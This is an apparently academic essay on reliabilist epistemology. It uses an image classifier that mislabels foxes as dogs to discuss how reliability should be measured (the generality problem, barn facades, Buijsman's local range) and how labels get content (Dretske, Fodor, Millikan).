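For comparisons such as the one between Smith and Jones, he suggests measuring reliability by the objective probability that a belief is true, given the evidence the person bases it on. The person may be wrong about this probability. We can apply his measure by counting what would happen, on average, to a million widgets.

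| | "OK" verdicts | Wrong "OK" verdicts | "Defective" verdicts | Wrong "defective" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Jones | 996,006 | 3 | 3,994 | 2,997 |

When Jones's detector reads "OK", the probability that the widget is OK is 0.999997, compared with 0.999 for Smith. Jones's overall ratio is worse only because three quarters of the widgets she rejects are fine. Most of Adler's discussion concerns the belief that a given widget is OK, so a reliabilist can agree that Jones does better on that belief. Adler resists using her error rate this way because he regards her errors as outside interference. But the errors still happen, and they make it hard to accept that Jones may simply believe a widget is defective whenever her detector indicates it. Comesaña thinks that Adler's story has two readings, and that Jones is more justified than Smith on only one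 of them.

A shelter worker who called every animal "dog" because nine in ten are dogs would be in Smith's position. Someone who uses the classifier on cats and dogs is more like Jones, because the classifier's answer depends on the animal. But the classifier is certain to be wrong about foxes. On Adler's view, this user could perhaps be justified in simply believing that an animal at the shelter is a dog, but not in a place where she knows that some of the animals will be foxes.

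On Comesaña's view, whether her belief is justified depends on the probability that the animal is a dog given her evidence. If her only evidence is the label, that probability is 0.95, 0.78 or 0.32, as calculated earlier, depending on how common unfamiliar animals actually are and how often the classifier calls them "dog". She can be justified without knowing either frequency. If her evidence includes a clear view of the fox, the probability is close to zero. Some reliabilists, including Bob Beddor, have extended the approach from beliefs to credences.

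### Several kinds of reliability

Smith's manager has another reason to complain, which is that Smith finds no defective widgets at all. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, argues that "mostly true beliefs" can mean at least four things, and that which one matters depends on what the person wants to know. For a classifier that sorts animals into dogs and others, they are:

- precision, the share of animals labelled "dog" that are dogs
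- negative predictive value, the share of animals labelled "not a dog" that are not dogs
- recall, the share of dogs that it labels "dog"
- specificity, the share of other animals that it labels "not a dog".

An art collector who wants to buy one genuine Picasso needs a classifier with high precision. If she wants to buy every genuine Picasso, she also needs high recall. Palermos gives the example of a cat detector that correctly identifies 10 of 11 cats but also labels 90 of 1,090 other animals as cats. Its recall and specificity are both above 0.9, but its precision is only 0.1.

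On the original test, the cat-dog classifier scores 0.95 on all four measures if we read "cat" as "not a dog". Now add 1,000 foxes and suppose it labels them all "dog". Recall stays at 0.95 because it depends only on the dogs, and negative predictive value stays at 0.95 because no fox is labelled "cat". Precision and specificity fall to 0.475. The classifier would still be useful to someone who wants to find nearly all the stray dogs in an area and can check each photograph later, but it would not be reliable enough to establish that a particular animal is a dog.

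Palermos thinks that "knowing most dogs" is a distinct kind of knowledge, which might need only moderate precision. It may be simpler to call it success at a search. Either way, a single reliability figure can hide the errors that foxes cause. Goldman's truth ratio for the belief "this is a dog" corresponds to precision, which depends on the mix of animals.

### A classifier that looks for support

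Some engineers have tried to build a test for justification into the classifier itself. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) started from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They treated the network's label as its belief and looked for justification in the training examples closest to the new input, comparing both the inputs themselves and the network's internal representations of them. They aimed to make each answer only as strong as the nearby examples allowed, and to identify regions where no assurance was possible.

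If all the training photographs near a new one show dogs, for example, they support the label "dog". If some show cats and others show dogs, or if there are none within a chosen distance, the program should withhold its answer. This method resembles the nearest-neighbour detector, but it also requires the neighbours' labels to agree with the network's answer.

Like that detector, it can miss a fox that the network places among dogs, where all the nearby examples support the wrong label. For a reliabilist, nearby examples justify believing a label only if labels with such support are usually correct. A test on cats and dogs can't show whether they are usually correct when the inputs include foxes.

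### Moral justification

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) say they think people who use machine learning are reliabilists in practice. They compare a bird classifier with an expert birdwatcher, who can identify a flycatcher without being able to describe exactly how. A novice who guesses correctly has a true belief but no justification, because guessing is unreliable. The classifier's opacity therefore doesn't prevent us from justifiably believing it, provided that the bird is of a kind it was trained on.

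They also describe a case in nature that resembles the fox example. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This method works well for finding water, but crude oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Smart and colleagues mainly argue that even a justified belief may not justify acting on it. Courts have used the program COMPAS to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. However accurate its scores are on average, a prisoner can't give the program new information or explain special circumstances. Smart and colleagues think people must be able to challenge decisions based on such scores, and that someone must be answerable for them. They propose adding human procedures around the program to meet both requirements.

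Goldman's theory concerns beliefs and was never meant to justify prison sentences, so this isn't really an objection to it. But it does show that no reliability figure can establish whether a particular label is correct. Suppose a warden fines a man for letting his dog loose in a nature reserve because the classifier labelled a photograph "dog", and the man says the animal was a fox. Even if the warden's belief was justified when he issued the fine, he owes the man a hearing, and he will have to look at the photograph himself, because running the classifier again can only return "dog" or "cat".

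## Over which inputs must reliability be measured?

Goldman's theory ties the justification of a belief to the reliability of the process that produced it, but any such process belongs to many types at once. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives an example adapted from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman. On a sunny Tuesday afternoon, Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near her house. Her belief comes from perception, vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and forming a belief about a maple tree while wearing clean Converse shoes. Some of these types yield true beliefs more often than others, and reliabilists face the generality problem of explaining which type determines whether Smith is justified. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, call process reliabilism "radically incomplete"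 without a solution.

In *How to Think about Reliability*, Alston (1995) quotes Feldman on two ways of choosing a type badly. If the type is so narrow that this one belief is its only member, the type is completely reliable when the belief is true and completely unreliable when it is false, so every true belief is justified and no false one is. If the type is as broad as "inferring", careful and careless inferences are equally reliable. Alston replies to the first problem that reliability is a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody has stretched. Even a type with one actual member has a reliability, which is the share of its beliefs that would be true over a suitable run of cases. But then someone has to choose the run of cases. For the woman who reads "dog" after the classifier receives a fox, it could consist of photographs of anything, photographs from the same camera,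 or photographs of foxes.

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, separates the question of what kind of process produced a belief from the question of which environment to measure that process's reliability in. A process might yield mostly true beliefs beside some rocks and fail to do so a few feet away, so a description of the process alone wouldn't settle whether it is reliable.

### What kind of process is it?

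Lyons takes his answer to the first question largely from psychology. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A person can multiply two numbers by looking up the product in a table, by repeated addition or by the method most people learn at school. These are three different algorithms, even though they give the same answers. A parameter is a general psychological variable that systematically affects the processing, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina. On his theory, two beliefs come from the same type of process when they share the same complete algorithm and parameter values. Seeing a tree at dusk and at noon can therefore belong to different types. The day of the week makes no difference, because it doesn't affect how people see.

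Suppose someone can't see the photograph and simply believes the label. She goes through the same mental steps whether the photograph shows a dog or a fox, and the classifier applies the same formula. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, concludes that Lyons's theory puts both beliefs in one type, and that other psychological theories do the same. For Comesaña, the type is believing something on the basis of certain evidence, and the user's evidence in both cases is that the program returned "dog". Olsson and Jönsson prefer the type that ordinary people would name. They draw on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people asked to name a Labrador in a picture overwhelmingly choose "dog" over "Labrador" or "animal". People would probably describe the user's belief at a similar, intermediate level of generality, as believing what the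 AI told her.

Buijsman may judge Lyons's view too quickly. Lyons counts similarity to a stored category template as a parameter. If the program is part of the process, classifying a fox that matched the "dog" category poorly might be a different type of process from classifying a typical dog. But this wouldn't distinguish classifying a typical dog from classifying a fox that matched just as well.

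James Beebe's solution does separate them. He requires the members of a type to solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure and with the same cognitive architecture. He then divides the type by every statistically relevant factor. In effect, a factor F is relevant in circumstances C when

P(true belief | C and F) ≠ P(true belief | C)

and the type that matters is the broadest one that no relevant factor divides further. Whether the photograph shows a fox is clearly relevant, since the label is always wrong if it does. So the fox belongs to an unreliable type, which seems the right result.

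The inputs can be divided further. The classifier mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 test dogs. If most of those mistakes were about dogs photographed from behind, camera angle is another relevant factor, and if it did worst with black dogs photographed from behind, so is colour. Since the classifier always gives the same photograph the same label, detailed enough descriptions divide the photographs into types whose labels are either all correct or all wrong. Reliability within each type is then 100 per cent or zero, not 95 per cent, and Feldman's first problem returns. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that Beebe's rule either gives no determinate result or makes reliability equivalent to truth. *A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018) accepts their refutation and proposes a repaired rule, which Tolly (2019) opposes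 in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

### Barn facades

If one type covers both dogs and foxes, its reliability depends on the surroundings. Goldman published the best-known example of this dependence in 1976, as a problem for his own earlier theory of knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Henry is driving through the countryside, points to a barn and says, "That's a barn." He is right, but the area is full of facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Goldman expected readers to deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because his way of recognising barns is unreliable there.

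The philosopher Robert Brandom asked how large an area "there" covers. Zalabardo (2017) quotes his version of the example at length in *Inferentialism and knowledge*. The county has one real barn and 999 facades. The other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, but in the rest of the country most of what looks like a barn is a facade. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 states with 100 counties each, that every county has 1,000 buildings that look like barns, and that each county in the other states has one real barn.

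| Region | Buildings that look like barns | Share that are barns |
|---|---|---|
| County | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| State | 100,000 | 99% |
| Country | 5,000,000 | 2% |

In the world as a whole, barns may outnumber facades again. Brandom argues that nothing in the world makes one of these regions the correct one, so the facts don't settle whether Henry is a reliable judge of barns. A classifier's reliability could also depend on the region chosen if foxes were absent from the shelter, common in the surrounding woods and rare in the country as a whole.

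Zalabardo replies that a theory of knowledge can use all the facades without drawing a border. On his account, a person who knows something must be much less likely to believe it if it is false. The chance that Henry believes he is facing a barn when he isn't is

P(believes | no barn) = P(facade | no barn) × P(believes | facade) + P(no facade | no barn) × P(believes | neither)

Henry almost always mistakes a facade for a barn and almost never mistakes an empty field for one, so the probability that he believes there is a barn when there isn't is close to P(facade | no barn). Each facade therefore matters in proportion to the chance that Henry is in front of it. Zalabardo assumes for simplicity that this chance falls steadily with distance, so a facade in the next field matters a lot and one in another galaxy hardly matters.

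For example, suppose that if Henry isn't facing a barn, the chance that he is in the county is 0.9, elsewhere in the state 0.09, elsewhere in the country 0.009 and abroad 0.001. Suppose also that facades occupy 80 per cent of the places without barns where he might be in the county and in other states, but that there are none in the rest of the state or abroad. The chance that he is facing a facade is then 0.8 if we count only the county, and about 0.73 if we count the whole state, the country or the world. Unlike Brandom's figures, which swing from one extreme to the other, this one barely changes once we include the whole state.

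Sherrilyn Roush, who also explains knowledge in terms of such probabilities, thinks that they bring back the generality problem, because someone has to decide which facts to hold fixed. A palaeontologist may know that a dinosaur called Bob was a vegetarian, but she might have become a taxi driver instead, so the probability that she would believe it if it were true is tiny. Zalabardo avoids this by using the ratio

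P(believes p | p) / P(believes p | not p)

because a possible career as a taxi driver lowers both numbers alike. For someone who believes whatever the cat-dog classifier reports, the ratio for "dog" is 0.95/0.05, or 19, when there are only cats and dogs. If a tenth of the animals are foxes, the classifier labels them all "dog", and cats and dogs are equally common, it falls to about 4.3.

The weak point in this reply is the source of the probabilities. Zalabardo thinks the laws of nature determine them, without any facts about the particular situation. But it's hard to see how laws alone could make Henry more likely to be near the barn he is facing than anywhere else, and the answer to Brandom depends on that. Facts about Henry's life would help, but the probabilities would be different for Henry the local farmer and Henry the tourist visiting every barn in the country. Zalabardo is right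 that a fox should count more if the user could easily have been dealing with one. To say how much more, he would need to know how common foxes are and how often the classifier calls them "dog", which the closed test couldn't show.

### Other possible worlds and normal circumstances

David Henderson and Terence Horgan think reliability should be measured over a wide range of possible worlds, including the actual one, and not just in one region, however carefully someone weights it. They imagine a place full of barn facades where every yellow building happens to be a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns, but the facades fool her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now believes that any yellow building is a barn. Fortuna is always right in this place and Athena is often wrong, yet Athena seems justified and Fortuna doesn't. Athena's skill would work in most possible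 worlds, while Fortuna's rule would fail wherever people paint other buildings yellow.

Peter Graham objects that this asks too much. Some birds recognise mates by beak colour alone, which works well where they live but wouldn't work everywhere. He thinks Fortuna's belief is unjustified because her method is reliable only by luck, so he requires only that a process be reliable for some reason other than luck. He measures reliability in normal circumstances, meaning those in which the process acquired its function. For eyesight, these are roughly the conditions in which it evolved. As Beddor notes, this lets Graham explain why someone can be justified even if an evil demon is deceiving her, provided that her eyesight acquired its function in a world like ours. If her ancestors always lived under the demon, her eyesight may never have acquired the function of showing what is there, and then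 there are no normal circumstances in which to measure its reliability.

Buijsman considers defining a classifier's normal circumstances by its training data or by its designers' intentions, since training and design give the classifier its function. A definition based on training data may exclude ordinary cases. Researchers found that a few pieces of black and white tape made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and tape on a road sign is hardly abnormal. A definition based on designers' intentions is no better, because designers can expect too much or too little of a system. The language model GPT-3 handled more tasks than its makers had expected, but that shouldn't make users unjustified in relying on it for those tasks.

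The training-data version also gives an odd result for the fox. The training photographs showed only cats and dogs, and the classifier labels 95 per cent of such photographs correctly. If justification depends on that figure, a person is justified in believing that the fox is a dog, even in a wood full of foxes.

Alston uses a looser range. He requires a high proportion of true beliefs over "situations of the sort we typically encounter", and accepts that this is vague and can change over time. By this standard, a thermometer is reliable even though it would give a false reading on the sun. Foxes would be relevant to the classifier's reliability in the wood but not at the shelter, though the classifier might still do much better with some typical inputs than with others.

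### Buijsman's local range

Buijsman considers a user who can't see an image and has to rely on a program's label, knowing at most that the program did well in tests. He calls this AI testimony and compares it with believing what another person tells you. He argues that nearly every such program is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. Many possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and most programs will still label them. Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus have also made a program label it an ostrich.

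Classifiers also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested a vision program on vehicles in different positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with complete confidence in their usual positions, but it misclassified the scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, an overturned school bus as a snowplough and an overturned fire engine as a bobsled. It was wrong in 97 per cent of the poses tested. Other programs have misclassified a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana and a mushroom on some wood as a nail. A program can also become unreliable because the world changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, fraud detectors that flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment stopped working well because many honest people had begun to buy it.

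Buijsman argues that people can still get justified beliefs from such programs, because the programs often do well on the inputs they actually receive. If all of a program's inputs belong to one type of process, as he argued against Beebe, reliabilists must measure that process's reliability over only some of those inputs. Someone who doubts that a good track record can justify belief could deny that people get justified beliefs from these programs. A reliabilist could also reply that the 97 per cent figure gives overturned buses the same weight as upright ones. If she weighted each pose by how often people photograph it, the program might be reliable overall.

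This reply does not apply to Buijsman's example of gender classification. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. Accuracy was about 99 per cent for white men but only 65.3 per cent for the group with the worst results. None of these faces is rare or abnormal, and the makers intended such programs for everyone. Buijsman thinks a user is justified in believing the program about a white man's face but not about a face from the group with the worst results. If reliability were measured over all normal or typical faces, the user would be justified in both cases or in neither.

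He therefore restricts the range in two ways. First, it should include only cases with similar contents, where the program gave a similar report or should have. If the report is "hammer", these are the pictures it labelled "hammer" and the hammers it missed. Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that vision programs were good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but bad at screens and printers, so an overall accuracy figure can overstate or understate a program's reliability for a particular kind of object.

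Second, the range should include only inputs close to the actual one. Buijsman borrows an example of a distance measure from research on explaining automated decisions:

distance(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Here x_k is the value of variable k, and MAD_k is its median absolute deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. Suppose that among loan applicants this deviation is $10,000 for income and 10 years for age. Two applicants who differ by $5,000 in income and 5 years in age are then at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. He also limits the range to plausible changes, so a face might have a different nose but not a third eye.

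The reliability within this range must also be non-accidental. Buijsman follows Graham in tracing this to how natural selection, learning or training shaped the process. This requirement is meant to exclude Fortuna if the range doesn't already include enough barns and buildings of other colours to do so. The range must also not be too small. Lyons describes someone who multiplies by adding. This works for 2 × 2, so the method would count as reliable if the range contained only that problem, but it fails when the range includes 2 × 3 and 3 × 3. Buijsman accepts that Athena's beliefs about barns are unjustified if the region of facades is large and varied enough to fill the whole range.

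He leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability for later work, and an appeal to training alone won't provide one. The program that treated snow as a sign of a wolf was trained on pictures in which snow and wolves appeared together. In a place where that correlation still held, the program's success would not be accidental by Buijsman's standard, although its rule looks very much like Fortuna's.

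### What the rule implies about the fox

The classifier reports "dog" for the fox photograph, so the relevant contents are reports of dogs and actual dogs. The closest inputs are the same fox from a slightly different angle and other foxes in similar light. If the range contains only these, every report of "dog" in it is false, and the user's belief is unjustified.

But some dogs look a lot like foxes, and a wider range of inputs will include them. Suppose the classifier labels everything near the fox photograph "dog".

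| Range | Foxes | Dogs | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Wider | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Widest | 400 | 7,600 | 95% |

This is Brandom's problem again, with differences in appearance instead of miles. Buijsman's advice is that the range should be reasonably large but not too large, which is compatible with all three rows. He could borrow Zalabardo's idea and give distant inputs less weight instead of excluding them, but he would still have to choose how fast the weight falls and how to measure distance. A fox in snow may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog in snow than to a fox on grass. A measure that reliably put foxes near other foxes would need to use features that distinguish them from dogs, and a test on cats and dogs doesn't show which features those are.

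Even with a narrow range, the choice between theories matters a lot. The table compares the lone fox at the shelter with an ordinary dog photographed in a wood where the classifier labels many foxes "dog".

| Where reliability is measured | Believing "dog" of the fox at the shelter | Believing "dog" of the dog in the wood |
|---|---|---|
| The place of use | Justified | Unjustified |
| Circumstances like the training data | Justified | Justified |
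| Many possible environments | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Similar contents and similar inputs | Unjustified | Justified |

The third row assumes that many of those environments contain plenty of animals that are neither cats nor dogs. Buijsman's rule, in the bottom row, gives the opposite verdicts from the top row because his distance measure ignores how often an input occurs. A rare fox therefore counts against a report as much as a common one does, and foxes elsewhere in the wood don't count against a report about a dog that looks nothing like them.

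### A verdict the believer cannot reach

The user of a gender classifier might be able to apply Buijsman's rule. Testers have published accuracy figures for different groups, and she may know which group the person in the photograph belongs to. To apply the rule, the user of the cat-dog classifier would need labelled photographs of foxes, and would also need to know that the current photograph resembles them. She would then have little need for the rule, because she would already have reason to distrust the label.

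Most reliabilists wouldn't regard this as an objection because, as Alston stresses, whether something is reliable doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell. Beddor notes that two people can therefore have exactly the same experiences even though only one of them is justified. For example, if two users in the wood each read "dog", one about an ordinary dog and the other about a fox, only one of them is justified under Buijsman's rule.

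But then the rule can't guide their updating, because neither of them can tell which user she is. If a tenth of the animals are foxes, the classifier calls them all "dog", and cats and dogs are equally common, each user should have the 0.78 credence in "dog" calculated earlier. Averaging over the two possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, also gives 0.78, so the rule adds nothing to the calculation.

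Some philosophers would say that the user with the fox has an unjustified belief but isn't to blame for it. Beddor illustrates this view with a driver whose speedometer has just broken. It shows 59 miles per hour when she is doing 61 in a 60 zone, so she breaks the limit but has a good excuse. Buijsman suggests something similar about people who don't know that a program is unreliable for their input, and allows that believing its output may be their only rational option. Beddor doubts that an excuse is enough in the case of the evil demon. A victim who seems to be drinking coffee has no better option than to believe that she is, so she seems to believe as she should. The classifier's user does have a better option, since she can keep a credence of 0.78 that the animal is a dog without simply believing it, or ask to see the photograph.

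She can use the evidence she already has. Beddor makes a related point about Norman, the clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. An adult with such a power would expect to have noticed some sign of it, so Norman has reason to distrust his hunches if he has noticed none. Beddor then imagines a clairvoyant baby, who hasn't yet had the chance to notice anything, and is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified. A user who knows that the program has only two labels and that the camera hangs in a wood is like the adult. She has reason to withhold belief even when the photograph shows an ordinary dog and the label is, by Buijsman's standard, reliable. A user who knows neither fact is more like the baby.

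The makers can use Buijsman's rule better than either user can. If they test the classifier on foxes and it nearly always returns "dog", they can warn people with woodland cameras not to accept that label without checking it.

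## Must a report have content before it can support a belief?

Someone has to decide what a classifier's labels mean before counting its mistakes. The makers scored 950 "dog" reports as correct because they took "dog" to mean a dog. Suppose someone proposes that this program's "dog" means "dog or fox". The test contained no foxes, so it gives no reason to disagree. Now suppose the test also includes 1,000 foxes and, as before, the program labels them all "dog".

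| Meaning of "dog" | Correct "dog" reports, original test | Correct "dog" reports, foxes added |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 2,000 |
| A dog or a fox | 950 of 1,000 | 1,950 of 2,000 |
| Anything that makes the program return "dog" | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |

Every report about a fox is an error if the label means a dog, but correct if it means a dog or a fox. With the second meaning, adding the foxes raises the hit rate from 95 to 97.5 per cent. With the meaning in the bottom row, the program can never be wrong.

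One argument is that reliability can't be all there is to justification. A hit is a true report, and a report can be true only if it represents something as being so. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, finds a version of this argument in John McDowell's work. A policy for forming beliefs is reliable only if it tends to produce true ones, so assessing its reliability requires assessing their truth.

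Goldman could accept all of this, because his theory is about beliefs, and beliefs have content. The argument also leaves open whether the label itself needs content. If the animal is a fox, the user's belief that it is a dog is false whatever the label means. And if the makers renamed the labels "A" and "B", the confusion table would still show that B appears for 95 per cent of dogs and 5 per cent of cats. B would be a sign of a dog in much the same way that smoke is a sign of fire, without stating anything. But smoke with another cause isn't a false report, so if the label is only a sign, it isn't a false report when it appears for a fox either.

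### The disjunction problem

Philosophers faced the same choice of meanings when they tried to explain how thoughts get their content. Causal theories start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, a fox seen at a distance or in bad light can cause the same type of thought. We want to say that the thinker has mistaken a fox for a dog, but if causes fix content, the thought seems to mean "dog or fox", which makes it true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because any mistake can apparently be turned into a truth by adding another "or" to the content. Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984).

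Correlation also doesn't settle which link in a causal chain a label is about. A dog reflects light, the light reaches the camera's sensor, and the sensor's readings become pixel values. The label "dog" is correlated with all of these. If the label is about a pattern of pixels, it is true whenever a photograph has that pattern, even if the photograph shows a fox.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply these points to trained networks. They argue that evidence that large models are becoming alike inside can't determine what any internal state represents. Researchers gather this evidence by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two cat-dog classifiers could agree about every photograph, including those of foxes, and their agreement would fit a state that represents "dog" and one that represents "dog or fox" equally well. This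 is easy to miss because "representation" in AI research may just mean an observed pattern of activation, as Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*.

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that only causes that operate in normal conditions count towards content. A fox in fog wouldn't count, so taking it for a dog would be an error. This works poorly for the cat-dog classifier, which labels foxes "dog" even in clear daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who confuses foxes with dogs in normal conditions may be thinking only of members of the dog family, rather than of dogs in particular. On that reading, the classifier's report about the fox is true, because foxes belong to the dog family.

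### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske argued that an internal state gets its content during a learning period. A teacher trains a learner to produce a state, X, in response to real dogs in good light, but not to foxes, stuffed dogs or papier-mâché dogs. By the end of the lessons, X has acquired the function of indicating dogs. If a fox later triggers X, X has failed to perform its function, and the learner has a false belief. Error is possible because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood.

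Training a classifier seems to fit this account well, except that the cat-dog classifier's training photographs included no foxes or stuffed dogs. Training penalises the network for giving a low softmax value to a photograph's correct label. Because every photograph showed a cat or a dog, the total penalty is the same whether we suppose that the network was learning "dog" or "dog or fox".

Fodor objected that lessons don't fix content even for a learner whose teacher was more careful. Suppose she sees a fox immediately after graduating, and it triggers X. If she had seen the same fox just before graduating, it would have triggered X then too, so we might as well say that what she learned was "dog or fox". The makers of a network can actually run this experiment. They can load a copy saved shortly before training stopped and show it the fox photograph, and it will almost certainly return "dog".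 (Another of Fodor's objections, that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word, has less force here, because the makers know exactly when they stopped adjusting the network.)

Dretske could reply that a fox in the training set would have come with a correct label, and that the network would have adjusted to it. But the makers had only the labels "cat" and "dog". They would have had to leave the fox out, add a category or decide that foxes count as dogs, and the choice would depend on what they meant by "dog". Dretske wanted to explain how meaning arises, so he couldn't rely on what the makers already meant. *Naturalizing Semantics* also argues that his appeal to learning doesn't show how misrepresentation is possible, and that Fodor's alternative has problems with error too.

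### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor instead compares the causal links themselves. Foxes can trigger a thought about dogs only because dogs can, since the thinker takes the fox for a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the thought, foxes would stop too. But if the thinker learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still trigger it. The link from foxes depends on the link from dogs and not the other way round, so the thought means dog. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. The dependence has to hold at a single time. A dog may salivate at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but that history doesn't make its salivation a thought about food.

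An engineer could imitate the test by retraining the cat-dog classifier. If she adds foxes with their own label, the network will probably still label dogs "dog". If she instead trains it to label dogs "cat", it will probably start labelling foxes "cat" too. These results would support the view that the label "dog" means dog, and therefore that the original report about the fox was false.

But she could also train the network to label dogs "cat" and to keep labelling foxes "dog". The link from foxes would then survive the loss of the link from dogs. Fodor would need to explain why this is the wrong way to break the link from dogs, and he couldn't say that it changes the label's meaning, since meaning is what he set out to explain.

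For "dog" to mean dog on Fodor's theory, the network must also be able to tell dogs from foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection about jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". Anything that stopped one mineral from triggering the thought would have stopped the other too. Each link therefore depends on the other, and on Fodor's theory the thought can mean neither mineral. The network that Li, Lu and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had almost the same features for dogs as for cats. If a classifier's features for foxes overlap that much with its features for dogs, neither animal's link to the label can break without the other's, and "dog" doesn't mean dog. A test on cats and dogs can't show whether the fox and dog features overlap that much.

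Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa also objected that a well-placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could. In the same way, an engineer can add 10 to a network's "dog" logit, which would produce the label even if no dog ever did. On a strict reading, Fodor's condition then fails for every label the network has.

### Millikan on function

Ruth Millikan holds that a report's content depends on how something uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates her theory with animals. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive when there really was danger, so the splash means that there is danger here and now. If a falling branch startles the beaver, the splash is false. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the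 frog darts out its tongue. This has fed frogs only when the thing was edible, so the visual response means frog food, and it is false when a drifting speck of dirt triggers it.

Natural selection gave the beaver and the frog these functions, but Millikan allows that individual learning can give functions too. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the idea to networks. If training optimised an internal state to respond to horses, the state represents horses, even if it sometimes responds to a cow at night. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* points out that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. This seems to matter little for the fox, because selection and training can both respond only to differences that affected success, and the difference between dogs and foxes never did.

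Fodor made the same complaint about evolution. Rabbits that freeze when they see a dog survive more often, but so do rabbits that freeze when they see anything that looks like a dog. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success, because only dogs, not look-alikes, eat rabbits. In training, one setting of the network's numbers succeeds over another because its answers match the makers' labels. If the network has a function, it is to return the label the makers would give, and they wouldn't label a fox "dog".

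Its function might change once someone uses it. At the shelter, workers send animals labelled "dog" to the kennels, which works only if the animals are dogs. Suppose a farmer connects an identical copy to a camera and a motor that shuts the henhouse when the label is "dog". He keeps the system because, over several years, it saves his hens from both dogs and foxes. On Millikan's theory the label should come to mean something like "animal that kills hens", and it would be true of a fox. Paul Pietroski objected to results of this kind. He imagined colour-blind creatures that begin to respond to red after a mutation. They climb a hill each morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that their inner state means "no predators here", although they have never encountered a predator and seem only to be seeing red.

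A theory based on history also has trouble with things that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person. On Millikan's theory, the duplicate's thoughts would at first have no content. Nicholas Shea accepts this but thinks the thoughts could acquire content through learning and feedback, and Landau and Keren find his view encouraging for networks, which never evolved. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the cat-dog classifier's exact parameters. On a theory based on history, the resulting program's reports about foxes would be neither true nor false, while the trained program's would be false. Yet both programs would have the same confusion table, and a user would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

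### People can supply the meaning

That comparison suggests the simpler answer that the network needs no content of its own, because people give its labels their meaning. The sign "%" means per cent because people agreed that it would. A column of mercury can measure temperature or atmospheric pressure, depending on what people use it for. The classifier's makers chose the English word "dog" as a label and defined a correct answer when they sorted the training photographs, so by their standard the label is false of a fox.

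The forum dialogue accepts this for a program that labels a raccoon "cat". We can call the label a mistake because our background standard is that only real cats count. One of the speakers compares such errors to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers. He wants a state that is wrong by its own standard, because he hopes researchers will be able to read a system's goals from its internal workings. The user with the fox photograph doesn't need such a state, because she wants to know whether to believe that the animal is a dog.

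Content that depends on people's interpretations may not be inferior to original content either. Hacohen and Vishne (2024) argue in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that even the contents neuroscientists assign to brain states depend partly on what they are trying to explain, since they routinely treat one state as representing several different things. If so, a brain state and a classifier's label differ less than the distinction between original and derived content suggests.

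The makers clearly meant "dog" to exclude foxes, but they may never have thought about dingoes or the offspring of a dog and a wolf. Nobody can count errors on these animals until someone decides whether they are dogs. Other programs sort pictures into groups without any labels from people. Such a program returns only a result like "group 7", and it has no accuracy until somebody works out what the members have in common and gives the groups a meaning.

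So the argument about hit rates shows that there must be a standard of correctness, but a standard that people supply is enough. The argument also helps the user less than it first seems to, because once "dog" means dog, the report about the fox is false but looks the same as a true one.

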